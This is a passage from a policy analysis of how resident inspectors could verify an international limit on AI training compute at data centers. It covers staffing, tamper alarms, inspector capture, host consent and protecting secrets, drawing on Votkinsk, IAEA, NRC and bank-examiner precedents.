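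**Answering tamper alarms.** If someone disconnects a tap, a resident inspector could reach it within ten minutes. In that time the whole example site could perform 2.4 × 10^23 operations, about a quarter of the limit in the MIRI draft. If a team took 12 hours to arrive, the site could perform 1.7 × 10^25 operations, or 17 times the limit, and the host would have time to reconnect the cable and invent an explanation.

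The parties could partly replace resident inspectors with a rule that, after a tamper alarm, the host must switch off the affected racks until a visiting team arrives. That would be tolerable if alarms were rare and each affected only a few racks, but very expensive if a fault in one tap shut down a hall.

**Choosing samples.** Random checks on stored data don't require anyone on site, because a verifier in another country can pick the hashes and the host can't predict the choice. Physical checks require people on site, and resident inspectors can decide at any hour to test a particular probe or disconnect a particular server. A visiting team can choose just as randomly while it is there, but the host knows that nobody will open a rack between visits.

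**Questioning staff.** Visiting inspectors can question staff well, and a trained interviewer among them may get more out of a technician than a resident engineer would. But residents can ask during the shift when something happens, before people have forgotten it or agreed on a story. They would also know which repairs are routine at that site.

**Resolving innocent anomalies.** Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in IAEA nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself indicate a violation. In his tests, unusual but harmless non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm almost all the time. If each probe gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 100 probes would produce about 270 a day, and a probe on each of the example site's 400,000 chips would produce about 45,000 an hour in total. Software would have to compare the alarms with the operator's log and dismiss nearly all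 of them.

If the log explained 99 percent of the alarms from 100 probes, about three a day would remain unexplained. Resident inspectors could look into those while the evidence was fresh. A team that visited monthly would find about 80 waiting, many of them impossible to explain by then. The inspecting government would have to choose between accusing the host on weak evidence and getting used to ignoring alarms. A host that wanted to cheat would welcome the second choice, because it could hide a real violation among the false alarms.

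The next table compares the three possible arrangements. It assumes that the inspectors already have an accurate inventory of the chips.

| Arrangement | What inspectors could establish | What they could miss | Where it might be adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, no workload evidence | That switched-off chips stay off, and that the cables match agreed limits | Almost any forbidden run on chips that are switched on | A complete shutdown, or a limit too high for the site to reach |
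| Instruments, no residents | What passed through the taps, and whether the probed chips did only declared work, if nobody interfered | Data sent around a tap, a corrupted recording, and the causes of many alarms | A high limit at a site whose work rarely changes, with racks switched off after a tamper alarm |
| Residents and instruments | The same, with witnessed recordings, surprise tests and prompt investigation | Disguises that the instruments can't recognize, and work on chips they don't cover | A low limit, once the instruments work on whole halls |

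Only the first arrangement is available now, so a post that opened soon would have to begin with a shutdown. The residents could guard the idle chips while engineers installed the instruments, and the operator could restart each hall when its instruments passed their tests. The host would then have a strong reason to help. At Votkinsk, missiles kept leaving the plant during the long wait for CargoScan, so the delay did the Soviet Union little harm. A data center would have to stay shut down during a delay, which would hurt the host and might tempt the inspecting side to prolong it. The agreement should therefore set test criteria in advance and give the inspectors a deadline for applying them.

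## Staffing the post, with lessons from nuclear, chemical weapons and bank inspectors

A permanent post needs people with different skills. Someone with a scanner and a checklist can record a replacement chip at the gate. It takes an engineer to decide whether a probe's alarm has an innocent cause, and inspectors may need an interpreter to question the technician who was on shift. The table is a rough staffing plan for the example site once its workload instruments are running. Filling one position around the clock takes about five people if each is on duty for 1,700 hours a year.

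| Job | Work to cover | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 62 hours a day of recording chips and searching people | 13 |
| Operations room | Two people at all times | 10 |
| Halls | A pair at all times for alarms, seals and spot checks | 10 |
| Workload evidence | Recording permitted work, investigating alarms | 6 |
| Instruments | Repairing cameras, taps and probes | 4 |
| Interpreting | One interpreter at all times | 5 |
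| Leadership and health | Leader, deputy and nurse | 3 |
| Total | | 51 |

The INF Treaty allowed 30 inspectors at Votkinsk, so an AI agreement that copied that ceiling would leave this site with too few inspectors. The number of staff needed at the gate is the most uncertain part of the estimate. If accelerators failed at the pessimistic rate of 30 percent a year, the gate would need about 39 more people.

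Contractors could do much of the gate and repair work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every US nuclear power plant, and its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) lets managers bring in contract inspectors for engineering inspections. But a contractor that also sells to AI companies has a reason to please them, so officials should sign the reports and decide which anomalies to report to their governments.

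### Rival inspectors or an international agency

If the United States and China made an agreement, they would probably inspect each other. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In larger agreements, they did so under about half of the mechanisms, and international bodies handled the rest. Those bodies handled 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections. The paper recommends starting with bilateral oversight of AI companies while building an international inspectorate for later.

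Negotiators chose these numbers, which may not be the ones that worked best. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, which gives some support for starting small.

Inspectors from the rival country have the strongest motive to find a violation, and their own government will believe them. An international agency could also cover sites in third countries, where neither rival may want the other's team working alone. But it would have trouble keeping experienced people. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how constant turnover in the IAEA's multinational staff made continuity difficult on long projects. Rival teams seem the better choice for American and Chinese campuses. Elsewhere, an agency could run the post, with at least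 one American and one Chinese inspector on every shift so that neither government has to rely on the agency's word.

### Nuclear inspectors at reprocessing plants

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which a state could use in a bomb. The IAEA's right to inspect such plants comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's verification. The agency's staffing has varied widely from plant to plant.

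At a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, IAEA inspectors were on duty or on call at all hours. The plant recorded its work on paper strip charts, and Ehinger and Johnson think this made it easier to follow than later, digital plants, because an inspector could see at a glance what was going on. Inspectors also learned their way around and could tell routine operations from odd ones. They found out that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, which meant nobody was measuring the plutonium in undissolved bits of fuel.

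At the Tokai plant in Japan, which opened in 1978, the IAEA has kept one inspector on each of three shifts whenever the plant is running, with extra people for a monthly inventory. Inspectors had been there around the clock for nine years when an improvement plan began in 1987, yet the plan showed that the agency did not understand the plant's operations well enough. Inspectors lacked detailed drawings, operating procedures and reliable figures for measurement error, and the operator often considered process information proprietary. A resident team at a data center could have the same problem if its access agreement covered the halls but not the software that schedules the work.

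The newer plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, has eight times Tokai's capacity. The IAEA relied more on instruments there, with more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. Ehinger and Johnson attribute this partly to the remote location, and think a plant within easy reach of Vienna could have relied more on people. But inspectors spent a great deal of time reviewing camera footage, and the equipment became much more expensive because tamper protection was added after installation. Ehinger and Johnson still consider well-trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource.

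They do not measure how detection with more people compares to detection with more instruments. Rokkasho has not provided a full test either. Its owner was still hoping to finish construction in 2024, according to a December 2023 article by Tatsujiro Suzuki excerpted on a University of Chicago site.

Two of Rokkasho's working arrangements, its joint laboratory and the timing of its operator's declarations, would transfer well to AI data centers. The IAEA and Japan have jointly run a laboratory at the plant since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. It gives inspectors quick results without shipping samples to Austria. A jointly run facility beside a data center could similarly repeat samples of its computation. On timing, Ehinger and Johnson advise that the operator should normally submit its declaration before seeing the inspectors' measurements, so that it can't adjust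 the declaration to fit them. An AI company should likewise hand over its workload log before it sees any readings from the probes.

### Chemical weapons inspectors whose task ended

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. At destruction plants, its inspectors verified that states destroyed the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. India's national authority for the convention, the NACWC, reports 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction sites, an average of about 45 per site.

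The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for weapons awaiting destruction are close to what a post guarding idle chips would need. According to the text published by the OPCW, the host must prevent any weapon from leaving storage except for destruction and must arrange the stock so that inspectors can reach it, but may continue standard maintenance.

Destroying chemical weapons has a natural end, unlike limiting AI training. States destroyed the last declared stockpiles in 2023, and SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers the Chemical Weapons Convention's original main task effectively complete. Clingendael's *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (2017) had already described a debate over whether the OPCW could shrink. An AI inspectorate would face a similar question when idle halls restarted or the host scrapped old chips. It could use short contracts for guarding and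 counting, and keep a permanent core of staff who can also carry out challenge inspections.

### Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

American regulators began placing inspectors at nuclear plants in a 1974 trial. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports that there were 20 resident inspectors in 1978 and that the Three Mile Island accident a year later sped up the program, which reached every operating site by 1981. A plant falls under the inspection program when it receives its operating license. The NRC assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. They observe work in progress, track the plant's condition and make the first assessment when something goes wrong.

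These residents mostly work weekdays. The NRC's rules allow a reactor site to go up to three consecutive working days without an inspector, and a plant that handles the most sensitive nuclear fuel to go up to ten. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) shows that the limit for those fuel plants was six days until 2025. Inspectors must spend at least 50 hours a year inspecting each reactor site at night, on weekends or on holidays, at times the operator can't predict. That minimum covers less than 1 percent of the roughly 5,600 night and weekend hours in a year.

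The NRC's inspection schedule may be enough to catch a worn pump, which will still be worn after the weekend, but a forbidden training run could start and finish on a Saturday night. An AI post could copy the NRC's unpredictable checks, but enforcing a low limit on training requires people on duty at all hours.

The NRC's division of labor between resident inspectors and visiting specialists is also worth copying. The agency expects residents at fuel plants to be generalists, and sends specialists from its regional offices for subjects such as radiation protection. Similarly, experts in chip security or network hardware could travel between AI sites while a few workload engineers stayed at each.

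In 2026 the NRC shifted the balance of inspection from visiting teams toward its residents. The NRC (2026) announced that it would cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38 percent but keep at least two residents at every operating plant. Most of the detailed changes affect visiting teams. For example, a 175-hour engineering inspection will take place every three years instead of every year, according to an NRC presentation. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) cites improved safety performance, inspections that rarely found anything, and savings on travel and staff. Residents will take over some of the visitors' work, and some document reviews will happen remotely. A directive from the NRC's commissioners shows that the agency was also moving resources from oversight to licensing. The new rules for residents came into force in July,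 too recently for anyone to have measured their effect on plant safety.

### The reversal over bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Federal law requires it to examine each one on site at least once a year. Visiting teams could do this, but the OCC has long kept examiners in the building at the largest banks. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), an audit for Congress, counted about 720 examiners for 20 large banks in March 2018, or about 36 per bank on average. These examiners review particular products and risks and follow their bank's condition all year.

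In December 2013 a team of foreign regulators invited by the OCC urged the agency to move resident examiners out of the biggest banks, according to American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks*. The OCC partly agreed, and in May 2014 it promised to have fewer residents and rotate the rest every five years, according to American Banker's *OCC plans to rotate resident examiners at large banks*. The agency hoped that examiners who saw several banks would bring a fresh perspective to each.

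A new Comptroller, Joseph Otting, dropped the relocation in late 2017, though rotation continued. PYMNTS's *Otting Reverses Policy And Lets Bank Examiners Stay* attributes the decision to the cost of separate offices. American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site* reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had a similar plan for most of its roughly 200 resident examiners, but few had moved by then. Neither plan went far enough to show whether working off site would have made examiners tougher or less well informed.

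### When inspectors start to think like their hosts

The foreign regulators were worried about what GAO calls "cultural capture", in which supervisors become less objective because they share the values of the people they supervise. GAO cites studies suggesting that regulators come to value the relationships they build through repeated contact and avoid decisions that might damage them. Some analyses list capture among the possible causes of weak bank supervision before the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

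The known scandals are only loosely connected to inspectors living on site. In 2015 a Goldman Sachs banker pleaded guilty to accepting stolen documents from a friend at the New York Fed, a case that is more about friendship and secrecy than lenient inspection. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, investigations blamed collusion between regulators and the nuclear industry, among other failings. But Research & Development World reports that Japan's rules did not let inspectors move freely around nuclear plants. Regulators can evidently be captured without living on site, and nobody seems to have measured how much residence adds to the risk.

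Inspectors from a rival country may be too hostile to the operator. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism. An American team in China might assume that every broken seal was deliberate, particularly if its government wanted a reason to leave the agreement. An agency's inspectors are more likely to become too friendly, because they might hope for a job with the operator.

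The NRC now lets a resident inspector stay at one site for ten years, up from the seven described in NRC (2022). Longer tours preserve knowledge of the plant. The NRC (1997) was already weighing objectivity against experience when its residents were becoming less experienced and more were leaving each year. The OCC moves the head of each large-bank team after five years and team leads after ten. However, GAO found that a team lead could stay at the same bank for 20 years and still satisfy the rule by switching to another subject.

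Tours at an AI post could be much shorter, perhaps two years, because the hardware changes quickly and few people will want to spend a decade in a foreign compound. Half the team would then leave each year, or about two people a month at the example site. New arrivals should overlap with the people they replace, and the NRC aims for about three months of overlap at fuel plants.

**Pairs.** The Americans at Votkinsk worked in pairs, and the NRC requires at least two resident inspectors at each site. A partner is a witness, which makes bribery and false accusations harder. But two people who have worked together for years may share the same blind spots, so the team leader should keep changing the pairs. There is no good evidence on how much pairing reduces capture.

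**Outside review.** NRC residents spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Their managers try to observe each resident at work once a year, assess their objectivity in the annual appraisal, and oversee enforcement decisions. The agency also discourages residents from attending social events with plant staff. At the OCC, specialists and senior managers review findings before they go to the bank, and an examiner who disagrees with a superior can appeal.

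GAO nonetheless found large gaps at the OCC. Examiners did not have to record the internal discussions or contacts with a bank that led to major decisions, and they had to delete drafts of important documents. The OCC had no policy of checking its own data for conflicts of interest when it staffed a team. It judged the risk of capture only by its media coverage and how often examiners rotated. It agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations and disagreed with five. GAO was auditing procedures, so its report can't show whether OCC examiners were too lenient.

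An AI inspectorate could measure this. With the host's consent, and without telling the residents, its headquarters could occasionally send someone through the gate with an unregistered board or run a disguised training job on a monitored chip. It could compare how often different shifts reported these tests. Reviewers elsewhere could reexamine a random sample of the alarms that residents dismissed. A falling detection rate would be a warning whether the cause was friendship, boredom or a poor instrument.

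### Reporting a violation or ordering a halt

Bank examiners usually respond to a serious problem with a written demand that the bank correct it. In the worst cases, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) can publicly order the bank to stop the practice. Those decisions go through several layers of review, which limits the damage one biased examiner can do but also takes time.

At an AI site, the agreement could let the team leader order the affected racks off for up to 12 hours after any of a few listed events, such as a disconnected tap or a blocked camera. Only the two governments could extend the order. Reporting alone would be too slow to stop a run under a low limit, and a power to shut down the whole campus at will would give a rival government enormous leverage over the host's economy. The narrower power would avoid most of both problems. Switching off a row of 40 racks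 for 12 hours would lose as much computing as stopping the example site for less than five minutes.

The list matters because it leaves less to the leader's temperament. A leader who had grown too close to the operator would have to explain leaving the racks on, and a hostile one could not order a halt on a hunch. The team should report suspicions outside the list and let the governments decide.

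### Auditors inside AI organizations

Inspectors at a data center would learn little about research that makes training more efficient, even though such research steadily weakens any limit stated in computing operations. The draft agreement published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* bans some of that research. Under its Article IX, an international agency could place "embedded auditors" in selected high-risk organizations, including former AI research organizations and projects that are hard to tell apart from banned research. The agency could also interview researchers and monitor where they work.

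The auditors would have no power to stop anything. Their information would go into reports for the agreement's Executive Council, with as much as possible kept confidential. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. The draft lists auditors only as one option and does not set their number, how long they would stay or what they may read.

Bank examiners are the closest precedent, because they too work in offices and look for risk in documents, software and conversations. But GAO worries that supervisors who depend on a bank for specialized knowledge can't view its information skeptically. A single auditor among 200 researchers would be in a worse position, since a banned experiment might differ from a permitted one by a few lines of code. A small team with access to code and experiment records, backed by specialists who cover several organizations, would have a better chance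 of spotting it. Even that team would probably miss work that researchers discussed only in person, so embedded auditors look more useful for deterring organized projects than for catching every experiment.

### Hiring people whom AI companies want

AI companies can pay experienced engineers several times a government salary, and very few people are at the top of the field. In a 2025 interview cited in a note to *Article IX*, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model.

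Checking a data center does not take the talent needed to build a frontier model. In the staffing plan for the example site, only the six workload engineers need detailed knowledge of how AI systems train, so ten such posts would need 60 of them. The other jobs require electricians, network technicians, security staff and interpreters. Many employers compete for these workers, but few would pay them as much as AI researchers. Embedded auditors are harder to recruit because they have to recognize new research ideas.

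Governments could lend some of the experts. The IAEA's project team for Rokkasho had around 35 members, including "cost-free experts" from the United States, France, Germany, Britain and Japan. The plant's operator also lent one, and Ehinger and Johnson credit this arrangement with clearer communication. An AI company's engineer could help just as much while the parties were designing a post, but should not inspect the company's own chips.

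A ban on large training runs would put researchers out of work, and the inspectorate could hire some of them. After the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian research to do, partly so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Former AI researchers would know where a colleague might hide a run. Some would also hope to return to the industry if the ban ended, which would give them a reason to be lenient with companies that might hire them.

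The usual remedy is a waiting period between inspecting a company and working for it. GAO cautions that too many career restrictions reduce the number of people willing to serve. Inspectors would accept a two-year wait more readily if the agency kept paying them, and the agency could afford to do that for six engineers per site.

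## Getting the host state to accept inspectors and keep them

A well-staffed post is useless unless the host state admits inspectors and keeps admitting them after the first serious dispute. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, hosted American inspectors at Votkinsk for more than 21 years. The arrangement survived a crisis in 1990 and ended in 2009, when Russia no longer got anything in return.

### Why the two rivals agreed

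The Soviet Union consented to inspections quickly once it wanted the INF Treaty. On March 4, 1987, the United States proposed a draft with comprehensive verification rules. By July, the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to some of them, including on-site inspection, according to *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021). Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December.

The United States was unlikely to accept unmonitored assembly of SS-25s at Votkinsk, so the Soviet Union in effect had to admit inspectors to keep the plant open. In return, the Americans offered the plant at Magna for inspection, where Soviet inspectors had much less to find.

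To win Soviet consent to monitoring under START, the United States agreed to be monitored too. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, explains that the United States declared its Peacekeeper a mobile missile, although it never deployed one on a mobile launcher. It also designated an assembly area at the plant that made the missile's first stage, so that Soviet inspectors would have an American site to monitor. This reciprocity was partly for show, and although it satisfied Moscow in 1991, it later proved to be the weakest part of the arrangement.

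The Soviet Union and the United States also each created an agency to manage inspections both at home and abroad. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* identifies these as the Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and the American On-Site Inspection Agency. The officials who hosted foreign inspectors therefore had colleagues living under the other side's rules, which gave them a reason to treat their guests fairly. The United States and China could set up similar agencies for an AI agreement.

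### The CargoScan dispute of March 1990

By early 1990 the Americans at Votkinsk lacked only permission to use CargoScan, the X-ray machine that could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 inside a closed canister. In February they declared it ready, but Soviet officials disagreed. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the officials raised concerns about the storage of magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point by citing the treaty and the memorandum the two governments had signed in December, but did not persuade them.

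The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015), a memoir by the former inspector Justin Lifflander, reports that the Soviet hosts also did not know how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel, and feared that the images would reveal details of its design. Lifflander writes that both sides were under pressure. In Washington, opponents of the treaty such as Senator Jesse Helms cited the X-ray machine's delay as evidence that nobody could verify the agreement. In Votkinsk, a town that depended on the plant, the Defense Ministry had warned of fines for late deliveries.

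On March 1 the plant announced that a railcar carrying a missile was coming out. The inspectors measured it by hand, confirmed that it held a missile, and asked for a scan. The Soviets would not move the railcar to the scanner. Both sides agreed to park it in a climate-controlled building inside the American compound, where the inspectors could watch it while their governments talked.

It stayed there for eight days. A newspaper column in Washington claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the Americans. Lifflander denies this. The guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and at one point put them on the floor while the two groups tossed a foam football. The plant told the Americans that its fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would help pay.

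On the evening of March 9, Soviet officials announced that the railcar would leave at once and that others would follow without a scan. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty right. He had the railcar photographed and asked the hosts to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors saw by flashlight that the missile had three stages, whereas an SS-20 had two. The railcar then left, and two more missiles went out the same day after inspectors measured their railcars by hand.

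Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The teams were led by George Look, who represented the US defense secretary on the treaty's joint commission, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defense industry. After five days, they agreed on changes to the equipment and procedures that met the Soviet concerns and still let the Americans measure everything the treaty entitled them to. By the end of March, inspectors were scanning missiles.

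### What settled it

The dispute showed how little power resident inspectors have over a determined host. The soldiers and the railway were Soviet, and the railcar stayed in the building only as long as the Soviets agreed to leave it there. The Americans could only record what happened and report it.

The inspectors' right to open a canister limited the damage because it let them confirm that the first missile was legal. They could not confirm this for the other two, which left in closed canisters. An AI agreement that depends on one disputed instrument should also give inspectors a cruder method to use until the dispute is settled, such as disconnecting the cables between groups of chips.

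Several things probably helped end the quarrel. The Soviet objections were specific enough for engineers to fix, and the experts worked beside the machine instead of arguing in Geneva. According to Lifflander, the United States called the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, so Moscow could change course without admitting guilt. Both governments were also negotiating START, and a collapse at Votkinsk would have damaged those talks. The record doesn't show which of these mattered most.

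Disputes of this kind are normal. START's joint commission issued 55 agreements and 40 joint statements over 15 years to deal with compliance questions, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, on the New START treaty of 2010. Most concerned matters such as where missiles could be and how to destroy them. In the report's view, parties that broke a rule usually did so to save money. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, would treat frequent and unjustified obstruction as a warning of bad intentions, but one quarrel over a new machine falls well short of that.

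A similar dispute at a data center would be harder to wait out. A missile can sit in a shed for a week without adding to the danger, but 10,000 accelerators running unwatched for eight days could perform about 7 × 10^24 operations, seven times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. Under a limit that low, the disputed hall would have to stay off until the two sides agreed, which might tempt the inspecting side to stall. Requiring experts from both governments to reach the site within three days, with authority to settle the matter there, would reduce that temptation.

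### The terms of life

The American inspectors lived at the plant gate, while the Soviet inspectors in Utah lived in a small town about eight miles from the gate of the plant they monitored. The table draws on accounts published by the Federation of American Scientists.

| | Americans at Votkinsk | Soviets at Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Three dormitories inside a compound of about 2.5 acres | Apartments on a five-acre site in West Jordan |
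| Recreation | Recreation space and a sauna | Clubhouse, swimming pool, spa, jogging path and tennis court |
| Moved in | Early April 1989 | April 18, 1989 |
| Going out | On request, 24 hours ahead, with an escort | To approved events, with an escort |

Phyllis Sanders, the American team's nurse, wrote in 1992 that the hosts refused requests to leave the compound about as often as they approved them. On approved trips, the Americans had to keep to the agreed place or activity. In Utah, the Soviet team chief received so many invitations to speak and attend local events that he had to choose among them, but the American hosts did not allow visits to private homes.

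Both sides relied on reciprocity. When Soviet inspectors at Magna asked for something, American officials considered what the treaty required and how the Soviets were treating Americans at Votkinsk, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet officials at Votkinsk brought up the treatment of their inspectors at Magna so often that the two American commanders, who took turns at Votkinsk, often flew to Magna on their trips home to see conditions for themselves. The host country built the inspectors' housing, and the inspecting country paid for it. The first permanent quarters at the two sites opened within about two weeks of each other.

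The rule gave each host a reason to be generous, because its own people would benefit. It also meant that a slight in Utah could lead to a refusal in Votkinsk, so the commanders needed a way to deal with small complaints early. At Magna, the two team chiefs dealt with many of these in weekly meetings.

Relations became warm despite the restrictions. More than 200 people came when the Americans opened their new compound to guests in June 1989. The post led to at least half a dozen marriages, mostly because the Soviet side had hired young women as interpreters and the American team was largely male.

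A host worried about the theft of a valuable AI model would see these friendships as a security problem. It might insist on confining inspectors as at Votkinsk, which would make it harder to recruit workload engineers who could live anywhere. The Utah arrangement seems better for most sites. Inspectors could live in an ordinary town under agreed travel rules, and the host could concentrate its security on the data halls. A few inspectors would still have to sleep near the gate so that someone could reach an alarm within minutes.

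### Why the Americans left Votkinsk

The last American monitors left Votkinsk on December 4, 2009, the day before START expired. New START, which replaced it, allowed short inspections but not continuous monitoring of any plant.

Russia's main objection was that the burden had become one-sided, since its own inspectors had left Utah in 2001. An unnamed source close to the talks made this point in RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009), and the Senate report gives the same explanation. Both sides' monitoring rights under the INF Treaty lapsed together, but under START the Americans kept theirs at Votkinsk for eight years after Russia's had ended.

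Semenov (2021), in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, reconstructs the negotiations from leaked American cables. The Russian military had come to see the monitoring as intrusive and disadvantageous. It also resented the attention to road-mobile missiles, which only Russia had. A Russian general complained that these missiles took up 2 of the 17 articles in the first American draft and 23 of its 135 definitions. Russia's chief negotiator, Anatoly Antonov, told the Americans not to expect Moscow to reconsider closing the post.

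The Americans tried two substitutes. They offered to withdraw their people if Russia marked each mobile missile with a unique identifier, gave 60 hours' notice before one left the plant, and accepted a television camera at the rail exit sending pictures by satellite. The United States would put a camera at a similar plant of its own. They also suggested stationing Russians outside the nuclear storage sites at two American submarine bases.

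Russia rejected both the camera and the posts at the submarine bases. Its Defense Ministry saw no value in watching the American sites and wanted identifiers on American submarine missiles too. The two sides eventually agreed to use identifiers for all their missiles and bombers. Offering to replace the resident inspectors with a camera did not help, because Russia objected to the unequal treatment as well as to the presence of foreigners.

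The American reasons were cost and declining usefulness. Gottemoeller (2020), the chief American negotiator, calls the post expensive in *The New START Verification Regime*. She notes that inspectors were seeing no new SS-20s and says the post would have had no purpose under the new treaty. New START also dropped the separate limit on mobile missiles and required 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that satellites could observe it leaving. By then, according to Woolf, Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. One inspector recalled that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

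Accounts differ on whether Washington wanted to stay. RIA Novosti reported on December 4 that Washington was still insisting on monitoring. But on December 1, The Washington Times (2009) had reported that the Obama administration had decided not to seek an extension and had signed closing procedures on October 20. The administration told Congress that it was "stuck" with a deal made under President George W. Bush. Paula DeSutter, a former Bush official, replied that there had been no deal, only a proposal that left out Votkinsk because the proposal would not have limited missiles.

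The cables help reconcile these accounts. The Americans asked for continuous monitoring in their first draft, then offered to drop it in exchange for weaker measures after Russia refused. Gottemoeller's argument that the post had no purpose therefore looks partly like a defense of a concession, though it is still reasonable given how few missiles were coming out.

Short visits were also vulnerable to politics. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, which ended inspections and data exchanges, according to Defense News' *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* (2026). The treaty has since expired.

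In an AI agreement, the United States could easily end up in Russia's position. Every known gigawatt-scale site is on American soil, so a simple size rule would send Chinese inspectors to the United States and no Americans to China. Washington might accept that for a while, as Moscow did, and then decline to renew. Giving each side the same number of posts would be more durable. The agreement should also link the two sides' rights, as the INF Treaty did, so that a country whose inspected site closed would have to nominate another or lose its access to the other side's site.

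### Protecting secrets

A data center contains much more that a rival would want to steal than inspectors could see at the gate of a missile plant. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists specialized chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights (the parameters of a trained model) as targets. It names foreign intelligence services and insiders among the possible thieves. A resident inspector from a rival state could be an insider working for a foreign intelligence service.

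In 1990, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested monitoring the perimeter and gates of sites that are too sensitive for inspectors to enter for long or repeatedly. Inspectors monitored Votkinsk this way for two decades, and the hosts could keep everything hidden except what left the site.

That answer is much weaker for AI, because the evidence of a forbidden training run is inside the building, and counting chips at the gate can't replace it at a large site under a low limit on training. The lower the limit, the further into the building inspectors have to go, and the more secrets the host has to risk.

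Model weights are the easier secret to protect. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a drive the size of a stick of gum, so inspectors should have no access to any machine that stores weights, and their equipment should stay on site. The host should be able to search inspectors when they leave the halls. Arms-control inspectors normally have diplomatic privileges, which could prevent such searches. An AI agreement would have to limit those privileges at the hall door but keep them in force at the inspectors' homes.

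Methods are harder to protect because inspectors can remember them. An inspector who spends two years checking a company's workloads will learn how many chips it uses for each job and when it starts a new model. Software could reduce the leakage by showing inspectors only whether a reading matched the declared work and keeping the raw recording on a jointly locked machine. But inspectors would need the recording whenever an alarm had no obvious explanation. Some leakage is probably unavoidable, and a host will accept it only if it values the limit on its rival more than the secrecy it loses.

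Under New START, Russia and the United States put soft covers over the front of an opened missile so that inspectors could count the objects underneath without learning their design. If the host said one of the objects was not a warhead, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Inspectors could also examine and measure a hard cover before the host first used it. A data center could cover sensitive network equipment in the same way, provided inspectors had first seen the empty cover and could meter the power going to the equipment inside.

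### Spying under cover of inspection

Gottemoeller insists that verification is different from intelligence collection, because inspectors should gather only what they need to check a particular treaty. But Woolf reports that START inspections also yielded useful information about weapons and procedures beyond the treaty's limits. The Senate report lists "over 20 years of observing Russian missile production" among the benefits of Votkinsk. One Republican aide told The Washington Times that the "whole point of arms control" was to learn more about Russia's forces.

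A host is therefore right to expect some spying, even if every inspector follows the rules. The extra knowledge that worries the host is valuable to the inspecting state, and it can also ease tensions. According to the Senate report, inspections helped show that some earlier American estimates of Soviet weapons production were too high. Knowledge of a rival's AI methods would do less to ease tensions, because the inspecting state could use it to catch up.

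The INF Treaty required each side to submit a list of its proposed inspectors in advance. An AI agreement could do the same and let the host reject a limited number of people without giving a reason. The limit should be low enough that the host cannot easily weaken the post by rejecting everyone with the right skills. The agreement could also bar workload engineers from developing AI for their own government for some years after they leave.

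### Military computing, private owners and sites abroad

Ideally, the host would keep secret military computing in separate buildings. Those buildings would still attract suspicion, and the host would want a way to answer it. The Office of Technology Assessment describes "invitational inspections", in which a state that refuses entry to one place voluntarily shows inspectors a related one, arranged to reveal as little as possible. For example, a host could open the electrical room that serves a closed hall and let inspectors confirm that the hall draws too little power for large-scale training.

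Military planners would also worry that inspectors were choosing targets for an attack. Brookings reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, and that Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain had supported American military and intelligence operations. Cooling systems, transformers and generators are the vulnerable parts. Satellite images already show most of the outdoor equipment, but the drawings that inspectors need for a baseline would show which pieces matter. The host could keep the drawings in a locked room at the site and let inspectors read them there but not copy them.

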